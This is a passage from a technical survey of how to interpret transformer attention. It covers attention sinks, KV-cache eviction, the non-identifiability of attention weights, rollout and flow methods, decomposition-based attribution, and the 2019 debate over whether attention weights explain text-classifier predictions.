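The output therefore moves by a/(1 − a) times the distance between the token's value and the output. *PeekKV* (2026) derives the same formula. Applied to the example, it gives:

| Token | Attention weight | Shift if its value is set to zero | Shift if it is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.911 | 0.020 | 1.88 |
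| 2 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.143 | 0.142 |

Zeroing and deletion have almost the same effect for tokens 2, 3 and 4, but deleting the sink moves the output about 90 times as far as zeroing it does. Deleting the sink increases the output's length from 0.168 to 2.05. The sink is therefore the least important of the four tokens when measured by zeroing, but the most important by a wide margin when measured by deletion.

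The large effect comes from the factor a/(1 − a), which is 10.2 for token 1 and 0.05 for token 4. The effect also depends on the distance. If a token has half the weight and its value equals the output, the distance is zero and deleting the token changes nothing, even though its contribution weight is 0.5, because the other tokens already average to the same vector. Adding the same vector to every projected value doesn't change the distance, so the bias problem does not arise.

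Goel and colleagues use the size of the shift as an eviction score. This score protects sinks automatically, whereas VATP scores them so low that it needs a separate rule to keep the first few tokens. Combined with H2O, the score improved LongBench results by more than 30% under block-by-block eviction, which the KeyDiff tests also used.

When several tokens are deleted at once, the output shifts by the sum of a(o − v) over the deleted tokens, divided by 1 minus their total weight (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026, *DropKV*). Individual shifts can partly cancel. Deleting tokens 2 and 3 together moves the output by 0.041, less than the 0.060 total of their separate shifts. Finding the set with the smallest combined shift is computationally intractable for long texts, so DropKV deletes the tokens with the smallest individual shifts. In small cases where Zhang and colleagues could check every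 set, the resulting shift was typically at most 16% larger than the smallest possible.

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image-generating models, weakens a sink instead of zeroing or deleting it. It adds log η to the sink's score, which multiplies the score's exponential by η. With η = 0.5, the sink in the example still has a weight of 0.836, but the output vector becomes almost twice as long. *OBCache* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) separately estimates the effects of setting a token's value, its key or both to zero. Zeroing a token's key differs from deleting the token, because the token then has a score of 0 and still receives some weight. In the example, zeroing token 2's key would raise its weight from 0.017 to 0.111.

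In real models, too, the effect depends on the intervention. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested sinks in transformers that process images, where the tokens are mostly patches of the picture. Some sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual length. Zeroing those values or swapping in a sink value from another image hardly changed the model's final representation of the image, but blocking attention to the same sinks changed it much more. Other sinks, which look the same in an attention map, had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token. Zeroing the values of these "broadcast" sinks also had a large effect.

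### What attention sinks are for

Researchers have proposed several functions for sinks. The most common explanation, from Xiao and colleagues, is that sinks receive attention that isn't useful elsewhere. If the sink's value vector is very short, this also keeps the head's output small.

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that some tasks require an attention sink. In the task Ran-Milo studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reads a special trigger token, and zero at every other position. If a one-layer model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, their values would have to be close to zero. But the model needs those same values to output the average at the trigger. So as the model's error approaches zero, nearly all the weight at non-trigger positions has to go to the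 opening marker. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position.

Ran-Milo also constructed a solution without a sink, using a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1. Trained models behaved as the theory predicts. The task is artificial, but some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to various tokens in computer code but puts its weight on the first token in Wikipedia text.

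Fesser and colleagues found further support when they trained image models with gated attention, which should make idle storage unnecessary. Sinks with short values fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks increased from 0.09 to 3.80, so idle storage can't be the function of every sink.

Barbero and colleagues instead describe sinks as a way to limit mixing. Each attention layer mixes information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' hidden states can become too similar to tell apart. A sink limits this by leaving less weight for the other tokens. In the four-token example, moving token 4's value by one unit moves the output by 0.045 with the sink, compared with 0.506 without it.

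If this explanation is right, sinks should be stronger in models with more layers or trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks with 128-token texts, but many with longer ones. They also measured the share of heads in Llama 3.1 that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. It was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Both trends fit the explanation, but idle storage could also produce them, for instance if larger models have more specialised heads that are seldom needed.

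Barbero and colleagues also removed the opening marker from a model that had always seen it first during training. The sink disappeared, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink, and its loss was the same with or without the marker. The first model depended on its sink, but the experiment doesn't show that excessive mixing raised the loss, because the model had never seen a text without the marker.

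The idle-storage and brake explanations are compatible. The first describes what a head does at a given position, and the second suggests why a deep network benefits from having many heads that do nothing. Both treat the sink's value as effectively zero.

Cunningham and Cirone disagree on that point and argue that sinks actively cancel other tokens' values. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value had a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with other tokens' values, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another. The values of many irrelevant tokens, each with a small weight, therefore add up to an output in a shared direction, and the sink's value subtracts from it. When they set the sink's value to zero in one head, that head's shortest outputs all moved towards the shared direction. When they gradually reduced the sink's value to zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose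 steadily.

The opposition is real, but it shortens a head's output only when the sink's weight is not too large. Suppose the other values all have length L, and the sink's value has length ℓ and a cosine of −0.2 to each of them. Adding the sink's term to the rest changes the squared length of the output by

a²ℓ² − 0.4 a(1 − a)ℓL

This is negative only if aℓ < 0.4(1 − a)L. If the sink's value is a tenth as long as the others, its weight must be below 0.8. Above that, the sink's value makes the output longer, and a value of zero would suppress the head better. Barbero and colleagues found that nearly half the heads in Llama 3.1-8B give the first token an average weight above 0.8. The first token's average contribution of 14.2% is also positive, so on balance its values add to the layer's output.

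Cunningham and Cirone also argue that a head's output is shortest when the sink has somewhat less than all the weight. This doesn't require the sink's value to point opposite the others either, because a short sink value at right angles to them would have the same effect.

The rise in perplexity is harder to explain if sink values have no effect, but it could have causes other than cancellation. The sink may supply a nearly constant vector that later layers depend on, so removing it would do harm whatever its direction. In the image models, replacing a broadcast sink's value with the head's average sink value did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's value, which suggests that such constants exist. The first token of a language model can also attend only to itself, so reducing its value changes its own hidden state and may alter its keys in later layers. A more direct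 test of cancellation would keep the length of the sink's value but rotate it at right angles to the other values when computing the output of every position except the first. If perplexity rose as much as it does with a value of zero, that would indicate that the rise comes from losing the opposing direction.

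## Why one layer's weights do not trace back to input tokens

Attention weights and contribution weights both refer to positions in a single layer. In the first layer, a word's position holds only that word's own vector, so a weight on the position is a weight on the word. From the second layer on, each position also holds information that earlier heads have copied there. In "the key to the cabinets", a first-layer head may copy information about "key" to the position of "cabinets". A second-layer head that attends to "cabinets" may then be collecting information about "key", but a heatmap of its weights would highlight "cabinets".

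Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT. They calculated how strongly a small change to each input token would change each hidden state, and converted the results into shares. The median share of the word at the hidden state's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. By then, another token had the largest share in 30% of positions. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is about six times an equal share. Brunner and colleagues could also identify the original word from 93% of the final hidden states, by applying a learned linear map and picking the closest token in the same text. The final hidden state therefore usually retains enough information to identify its own word, but most of the influence on it comes from other words.

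Attention weights also don't show the information carried by the residual connection, through which each layer adds to a hidden state instead of replacing it. A position keeps its existing contents even if every head there gives the position itself no weight. Information that a head moved in layer 3 is still available in layer 20 unless a later layer cancels it. A token can therefore affect the prediction through a position that its information reached in an early layer, even if every later head gives the token's own position no weight.

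### Many weight patterns can give the same output

Even within one layer, a head's output doesn't determine its weights. If a value vector has 128 coordinates, the projected values span at most 128 dimensions, so their weighted sum places at most 128 conditions on the weights. The requirement that the weights add up to 1 is one more. In a text of 8,192 tokens, the last position has 8,192 weights, which leaves at least

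8,192 − 128 − 1 = 8,063

independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the output. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions doesn't make a weight negative. The rest of the model receives only the head's output, so the prediction stays the same too. Brunner and colleagues concluded that attention weights are not identifiable when the text is longer than the head dimension. With a causal mask, the count at position i is i − 129, so the argument says nothing about the first 129 positions.

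The four-token example has 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 free direction. With the same projected values as before, every column of this table gives the same output, (0.162, 0.044):

| Token | Attention weight | Token 4 at zero | Another query | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.911 | 0.822 | 0.897 | −0.0003 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.204 |
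| 4 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.044 | −0.136 |

The second column of weights is the extreme case. Token 4 supplied 85% of the original output, yet the head could have produced the same output with almost no weight on it. This doesn't mean that the output is independent of token 4, because the alternative works only if the weights on tokens 2 and 3 rise to 6.4 and 2.6 times their original values, and nothing makes them rise this much when token 4 is deleted. Non-identifiability means that the weights can't be recovered from the output, but it isn't evidence that the model could do without the tokens that have the weight.

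A second objection is that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that Brunner and colleagues had considered only how a head uses its weights, not how it computes them from keys and queries. The scores for a whole text form a matrix whose rank is at most the number of coordinates in a key, and most conceivable weight patterns would need a matrix of higher rank.

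In the four-token example, the keys of tokens 2, 3 and 4 lie at equal intervals along a straight line. For any query, token 3's score is therefore halfway between those of tokens 2 and 4, and its weight is the geometric mean of theirs. The pattern with token 4 at zero breaks this rule, so no query can produce it. Along the free direction, only the original pattern and the one under "Another query" obey the rule. The query (0.78, −0.54) produces the second pattern, which resembles the original and ranks the tokens in the same order. Similarly, in a real head with fixed keys, a query with 128 coordinates has to meet up to 128 conditions to keep the output the same, so one would expect a few isolated alternatives rather than a continuous range.

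If the keys can change as well, the weights can vary more without changing the output, but it is unclear how much more. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a classifier of film reviews whose keys had 64 coordinates. For each sampled review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights that left the output unchanged, and found that the head could produce none of them. But they generated the alternatives at random, and a random matrix almost always has the highest possible rank, so the test would have missed any alternatives of low rank. They also proved that low-rank alternatives exist without the softmax. They conclude that weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues thought, but still not unique.

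### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. The weights at one position form a vector with one coordinate per token. Some directions in that space contribute nothing once multiplied by the projected values, and effective attention is the weight vector minus its projection onto those directions. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) describes how to find them with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions. The directions to remove are those with a singular value of zero.

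In the example, the sink has a short projected value, and effective attention reduces its weight from 0.911 to almost exactly zero. Token 4 then has the largest weight. The effective weights no longer add up to 1, and some can be negative.

Sun and Marasović found a similar change in BERT models trained on five language tasks. They sorted attention maps by visual pattern. In one pattern, a vertical stripe, most positions attend to the same few tokens. On a question-answering task, the share of maps with only this pattern fell from 28% to 5% when they switched to effective attention. The marker that separates two passages lost most of its prominence, as did punctuation, while nouns and verbs gained. The marker that opens the text kept its weight; the classifier uses that marker's final hidden state.

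Effective attention, however, spreads credit evenly over tokens with similar values, because it is the set of numbers with the smallest sum of squares among all those that give the same output. Two tokens with identical projected values always get identical effective attention, even if one had a weight of 0.5 and the other had almost none, so that deleting the second would hardly change the output. In long texts, where thousands of values share 128 dimensions, many tokens probably get credit in this way for information that the head took from other tokens.

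Naim and Asher object that effective attention is hard to interpret because it isn't a probability distribution. Their replacement, efficient attention, removes only the directions that also leave the sum of the weights unchanged, so the result still adds up to 1. They also offer a proof that it is never negative, but the last column of the table is a counterexample, with −0.136 for token 4. Both methods start from the same weights and preserve the same output, but token 4, which supplies most of that output, has the highest effective attention and the lowest efficient attention of the four tokens.

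### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods that account for mixing across layers, which neither correction does. Both methods use only the attention weights and represent the network as a graph that connects each position in one layer to the positions in the layer below.

The first method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection:

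1. Average the attention weights over all the heads in each layer.
2. Average the result with the identity matrix, in which each position attends only to itself. This stands for the residual connection, so half of each position's contents comes from the position itself.
3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together.

Take two tokens and two layers, with no causal mask. In layer 1, position 1 gives itself a weight of 0.2 and position 2 a weight of 0.8, while position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.4 and itself 0.6. In layer 2, position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.9 and itself 0.1. After step 2, these become:

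| | To position 1 | To position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, position 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The final state at position 2 can get information from token 1 along two paths, one through each position in the middle. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives

token 1: 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.38

token 2: 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.62

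The last layer gave position 1 a weight of 0.9, but rollout attributes only 38% of the final state to token 1. The difference comes partly from the residual connection and partly from position 1 already holding a lot of information about token 2.

Attention flow, the second method, treats each weight as the capacity of a connection and finds the largest total flow from the final position to each token. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity connection, and paths that share a connection also share its capacity. In the example, no paths to the same token overlap, so the flow to token 1 is min(0.45, 0.60) + min(0.55, 0.20) = 0.65, and the flow to token 2 is 0.40 + 0.55 = 0.95. These values can add up to more than 1 because they are not shares. Flow is much slower to compute than rollout, because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with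 the square for rollout.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They measured each token's leave-one-out effect on the probability of the correct answer by replacing the token with an "unknown" token. The last layer's raw weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, which fits the idea that mixing is the problem, since only first-layer weights apply directly to input tokens. But the gain from rollout and flow did not carry over to a larger model, a compressed version of BERT that classifies film reviews. For that model, the last layer's raw weights, rollout and flow all had correlations between 0.09 and 0.14 with gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each token.

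Both methods leave out most of the computation between one layer's attention weights and the next's. They ignore value vectors, so an attention sink counts at its full weight even when its value vector is near zero. They treat all heads in a layer as equally important and assume that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. They also leave out the feed-forward layers. Their numbers are never negative, so they can't represent one token's information cancelling another's.

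Abnar and Zuidema designed both methods for models in which every position sees the whole text, and warned that a causal mask would bias them towards early tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that rollout assigns to it in one layer stays there through later layers. Suppose every later position gives the first token 70% of its attention, which is about the average in Llama-3.1-8B. Rollout halves this to 35% per layer, leaving 65% for the other tokens. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together have 0.65³², or about one millionth.

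### Following each token's share of the hidden state

Decomposition methods fix many of these omissions by following vectors instead of weights. DecompX, a method from 2023, writes every hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and passes each vector through the network separately. With the attention weights held fixed, an attention layer only multiplies vectors by matrices and adds them up, so it acts on each part independently. The residual connection then adds each part at its actual size, so there is no need to assume that it contributes half. Feed-forward layers are harder because they are not linear, so DecompX replaces each activation function with a straight line through zero that gives the correct result for the current input. The parts still add up to the true hidden state, and each token ends up with a positive or negative share of the prediction.

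Holding the weights fixed has a cost. A token that affects the prediction by changing where a head attends gets no credit for that, and this is exactly how a sink with a short value acts. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, include this effect. Their method, LTP, starts from the output token and works backwards in a single pass, dividing the credit in each head among the queries, keys and values. For queries and keys, it uses the rate at which the head's output changes when token j's score rises, which is

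aⱼ (vⱼ − o)

In the four-token example, this vector has length 0.168 for the sink and 0.136 for token 4. Their terms in the output had lengths of 0.020 and 0.143, so including the scores makes the sink look more important than token 4. However, the user has to choose how to divide the credit among the three paths, and because the softmax is approximated, the shares no longer add up exactly to the output.

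Jantsch and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each method, they blanked out the tokens it ranked highest, and separately all the others, and measured the probability that the model still assigned to the correct answer. The table gives the probability with the other tokens blanked out minus the probability with the top-ranked tokens blanked out, in percentage points, so higher is better. DePass is another decomposition method, from 2025.

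| Method | Factual recall | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Last layer's attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention averaged over the model | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Rollout did worse than uncorrected attention on all three tasks, and worse than chance on factual recall. Its bias towards early tokens is a likely reason. Tracing information through the layers too crudely can therefore give worse results than not tracing it at all. Plain averages of attention did surprisingly well, especially when the answer was in a passage the model had just read, where they came within three points of LTP. Averaging over the whole model may help because no single layer's weights have to be right. Attention was far behind on film reviews, where there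 is no one answer to locate.

*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps the flow calculation but replaces the attention weights with an "information tensor", which can also include gradients, and uses the tensor's entries as the capacities.

### Different attention patterns, same behaviour

The identifiability argument concerns one head with everything else held fixed, but separately trained models can differ much more. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied small transformers that learn to produce strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]". The right closing bracket depends on the most recent unmatched opening bracket, so the obvious design is a head that attends to that opening bracket.

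They proved that a two-layer transformer can do the task with perfectly uniform attention. A matched pair of brackets doesn't affect what comes next, so the values of the two brackets can cancel. An average over the whole text then keeps only the unmatched brackets, and a large enough feed-forward network can compute from this average which one to close. A map of this model's attention would show no pattern, even though the model solves the task.

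Ordinary training didn't usually produce the obvious design either. Wen and colleagues trained models from 40 random starting points, and all of them reached at least 97% accuracy. They then compared the models' attention maps on one string of 16 brackets. The average squared difference between two maps was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random maps. It fell to 0.24 when they replaced the first layer with a fixed one that supplied only each bracket's type and depth. So the task alone doesn't determine the attention pattern, but constraining the first layer can largely determine it. When the first layer is trained, a head's map is a poor guide to the model's method, and a neat pattern in one model may be absent from another that works just as well.

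To test how much a head's pattern matters, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced heads' weights in BERT and five similar models with each head's average weights over many texts, so the weights no longer depended on the text, though the values still did. Scores on six tasks fell by 8% on average when every head was replaced and hardly fell when half were. Scores fell more for the more accurate models.

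The average does not show how much the loss varies between tasks. Hassid and colleagues put the largest loss at 20%, but in their results for RoBERTa-base, the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31, a loss of a third. Some other tasks barely need attention. Accuracy at judging film reviews fell from 91% to 87% with constant weights, and was still 80% when the heads did nothing. The loss was much larger for predicting missing words, which most of these models were trained to do. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by roughly three to four and a half if the logarithms are natural.

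A model's tolerance for constant weights also depends on whether it has time to adapt. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, trained language models with 124 million parameters and froze a quarter of the heads to their average patterns, choosing those whose weights varied least between texts. The frozen weights depended only on a token's position and its distance from the current one. Freezing the heads 25% to 60% of the way through training raised final perplexity by about 0.7%, while freezing them after training raised it by 8.2%. The 8.2% figure is the relevant one for explaining a finished model. A model can learn to manage without text-dependent attention in these heads, but a model that already has it uses it.

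Li and colleagues also froze heads in Qwen3-4B without training the model further. With 10% of the heads frozen, accuracy on five tasks fell by an average of only 0.37 percentage points. A head like this has nearly the same attention map for every text, so its map can't explain why the model treats two texts differently. Any such difference has to come from the values or from other heads.

Freezing the attention weights is a much stronger restriction than freezing the matrices that compute them. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained models with each restriction. In the first, the query and key matrices kept their random starting values, but the attention weights still depended on the text through the hidden states. This model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was about a third higher than a normal transformer's, and it could look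 up an item in a list of pairs with 97% accuracy. In the second, the attention weights themselves were random and the same for every text. Its perplexity was 2.6 times the normal level and its look-up accuracy was 11%, yet it classified the sentiment of reviews slightly better than the normal model (92.6% against 90.6%). Training on a task like sentiment classification does little to make attention weights informative, whereas retrieving a particular item requires weights that depend on the text.

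*Deconstructing Attention* (2025) tested simplified forms of attention in models with 500 million parameters. One form raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 38.1 to 79.9 when every layer used it, but performed about as well as standard attention when only some layers did. A head in such a mixed model could have uninformative weights without visibly affecting the model's performance.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) studied when attention begins to depend on the particular text. They calculated each head's average attention from one vocabulary item to another, such as from "was" to "October", over a large collection of texts. Early in the training of three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they could replace every head with these averages without making the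 models' predictions worse. The averages stopped being sufficient around the time the models learned induction, which is continuing a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text.

Adler and colleagues then measured how much a head responds to context by the gap between its actual output and the output its averages predict. The gap has two parts, one from unusual weights and one from unusual values. When they ranked heads by the size of this gap, many heads already known for learning from examples in a prompt were near the top. Comparing weights with their averages would also make a heatmap easier to read, because it would distinguish a large weight that a head always gives to a certain pair of words from a departure from the usual weight, which must come from something in the particular text.

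## Tests on text classifiers: the dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers began arguing in 2019 over whether attention weights explain predictions. Most of their evidence came from recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer, which are much simpler than transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary, called the hidden state. The networks in these studies usually read in both directions, so the hidden state at each word could hold information from the whole text. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and an output layer turns the sum into a label. Such a model has only one set of attention weights per text, but it mixes information between positions before the attention layer.

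### Attention weights and measured importance

Jain and Wallace expected that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction.

They first compared the weights with two measures of importance, the leave-one-out effect and a gradient, on tasks that included classification and question answering. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a word's input vector is scaled up or down, with the attention weights held fixed. For contrast, they trained averaging models, in which each hidden state depends only on its own word. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between the weights and each measure, with a range where the averages for a task's two labels differ.

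| Task | Average length in tokens | Gradient, recurrent | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDb) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
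| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

For the recurrent model on IMDb, a tau of 0.37 means that the weights and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for a random ranking. For the hockey and baseball posts, they agree on only 54% to 57% of pairs. Agreement is much higher in the averaging models, so the low agreement seems to come from how the recurrent network computes its hidden states.

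### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights in trained models, leaving the hidden states alone. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts, the median change was small, even when one word had originally received most of the attention.

They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 when no word gets weight in both sets. Swapping the weights of tokens 1 and 4 in the four-token example gives 0.48. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69. In the scathing film review where the original weights highlighted "waste", the alternative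 weights highlighted "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review was still 0.01.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, probably because a few words, such as the name of the disease, are enough to identify a positive case.

Later measurements make the effect of shuffling look larger. Tutek and Šnajder trained very similar models and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. Shuffling lowered F1 by 5.0 points on SST, 13.4 on IMDb and 22.4 on the anaemia task. On the diabetes task, F1 fell to zero. The median change in probability can therefore be small even when many labels are wrong, and these models depended on their weights more than the film review suggests.

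### Erasing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the output layer, regardless of which words those states came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the label changed. Within one layer, zeroing a token's weight and rescaling the rest is the same operation as evicting that token from a KV cache.

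Their main models weight the sentences of a text in a final attention layer, and the texts averaged between 4 and 16 sentences. Erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the label in only 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, while erasing a random other sentence changed it in about 2% to 5%. The largest weight was therefore informative, but in most texts the model gave the same label without that sentence.

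Serrano and Smith then erased items one after another until the label changed, and compared several orders. Starting with the largest weights usually took fewer erasures than a random order. But it often took more than ordering items by gradient, which measures how quickly the model's confidence in its label rises with each item's weight. In each of 16 models that mix information between positions before attention, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Some models kept their label for the typical text until almost every item was gone.

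Attention is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its weights have no sign. A sentence that counts against the chosen label can have a large weight, and erasing it makes the model more confident in that label. Ordering by gradient erases such sentences last. The result is strong evidence against reading the weights as a list of reasons for a label, but weaker evidence against reading them as a list of influential sentences, some for the label and some against. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their tests used the stricter definition.

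The amount of mixing mattered here too. The label changed after far fewer erasures when each hidden state drew only on its word and two neighbours on either side. It changed after even fewer when there was no mixing, and in that case the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

### The reply: does the model need these weights, and could it learn others?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation tests convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. Their success was unsurprising because they could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one probability. They had not shown that any single model would produce such weights.

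Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they trained the same recurrent model with equal attention weights on every word, to see whether the task needs learned attention. In the second, they trained the ordinary model from eight random starting points, to see how much the attention weights vary without adversarial training. In the third, they froze the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and used them in a simpler model that processes each word on its own. In the fourth, they trained a complete adversarial model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores for the first and third tests, and its last row uses attention weights from the fourth.

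| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
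| Word by word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On two news tasks, training with equal attention weights lowered scores by less than a point (on a scale of 100). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, arguing that attention can't explain a model that doesn't need it. But this test shows only whether a task requires attention, and a trained model can depend on attention even when the task doesn't require it. When Tutek and Šnajder made the weights equal after training, their hockey and baseball model lost 9.8 points, compared with 0.8 for a model trained with equal weights from the start. On IMDb the losses were 10.0 and 2.3.

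Eight models trained from different random starting points gave a baseline for how much attention weights normally vary. On SST, the weights hardly varied between the models. They varied a great deal for texts in the no-diabetes class, so very different adversarial weights for those texts are less surprising.

The results with frozen weights are the best evidence that attention learns something real. On all four tasks, the word-by-word model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on IMDb it matched the recurrent model. The adversary's weights either didn't help or made performance worse, except on the anaemia task. However, the recurrent model computes its weights after reading the whole text, so the weights may carry information about its prediction, for instance by favouring positive words in reviews it has already classified as positive.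 Weights can also help a second model without reflecting what the first one relied on.

The results from the trained adversaries support both sides. On IMDb, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original. On the diabetes task, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention is easy to manipulate in most of these models, but searching separately for each text had made it look much easier than it is.

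It is less clear what an adversary proves about the original model, because the adversary has different parameters and may reach the same label by a different route. Both sets of weights could then be accurate, each for its own model. Tutek and Šnajder also doubt the test for practical reasons. An adversary that has to copy the original's mistakes will probably learn similar patterns in the text, and one can't tell from a high divergence whether the new weights are absurd or just another reasonable choice.

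### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most quoted argument is that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation. How much this settles depends on why several sets of weights give the same prediction, and a formula from Tutek and Šnajder helps to separate the reasons. The output layer computes a logit, a number that becomes the probability of a positive label (0 means 50%). Because the attention weights add up to 1, the logit is a weighted average:

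logit = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the logit the model would give if all the attention were on position i.

Suppose two sentences of a review are equally negative, each with p = −4, and everything else is neutral, with p = 0. If the first sentence gets 0.9 of the weight and the second 0.05, the logit is −3.8 and the probability of a positive review is 2%. Exchanging the two weights doesn't change the output. The original heatmap is an explanation because it correctly shows that the prediction came mostly from the first sentence, but the model could have made the same prediction with other weights. The heatmap would also mislead a reader who wanted to know what would happen without the first sentence. Deleting that sentence and rescaling the remaining weights gives the second sentence half the weight and a logit of −2, so the review is still classified as negative, with a 12% probability of being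 positive. For this kind of redundancy, Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction is a good answer to Jain and Wallace.

This argument is weaker when the alternative heatmaps arise because the network mixes information between positions. The word "was" carries no information about the quality of a film. If all the weight can move to "was" without changing the verdict, the recurrent network has probably already copied the verdict into the hidden state at that position. A heatmap that highlights "was" then correctly shows which position the classifier used, but wrongly suggests that the word itself mattered. The same could be true of the original heatmap, which highlights "waste".

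Tutek and Šnajder found that mixing of this kind was common. In their AG News classifier, which separates business from world news, the average position on its own gave a probability of 0.887 for the label. The logit lies between the smallest and largest pᵢ, so if every position has a value between 2 and 3, any weights will give a probability between 0.88 and 0.95. Adding recurrent layers made the mixing worse. On IMDb, shuffling the weights lowered performance by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

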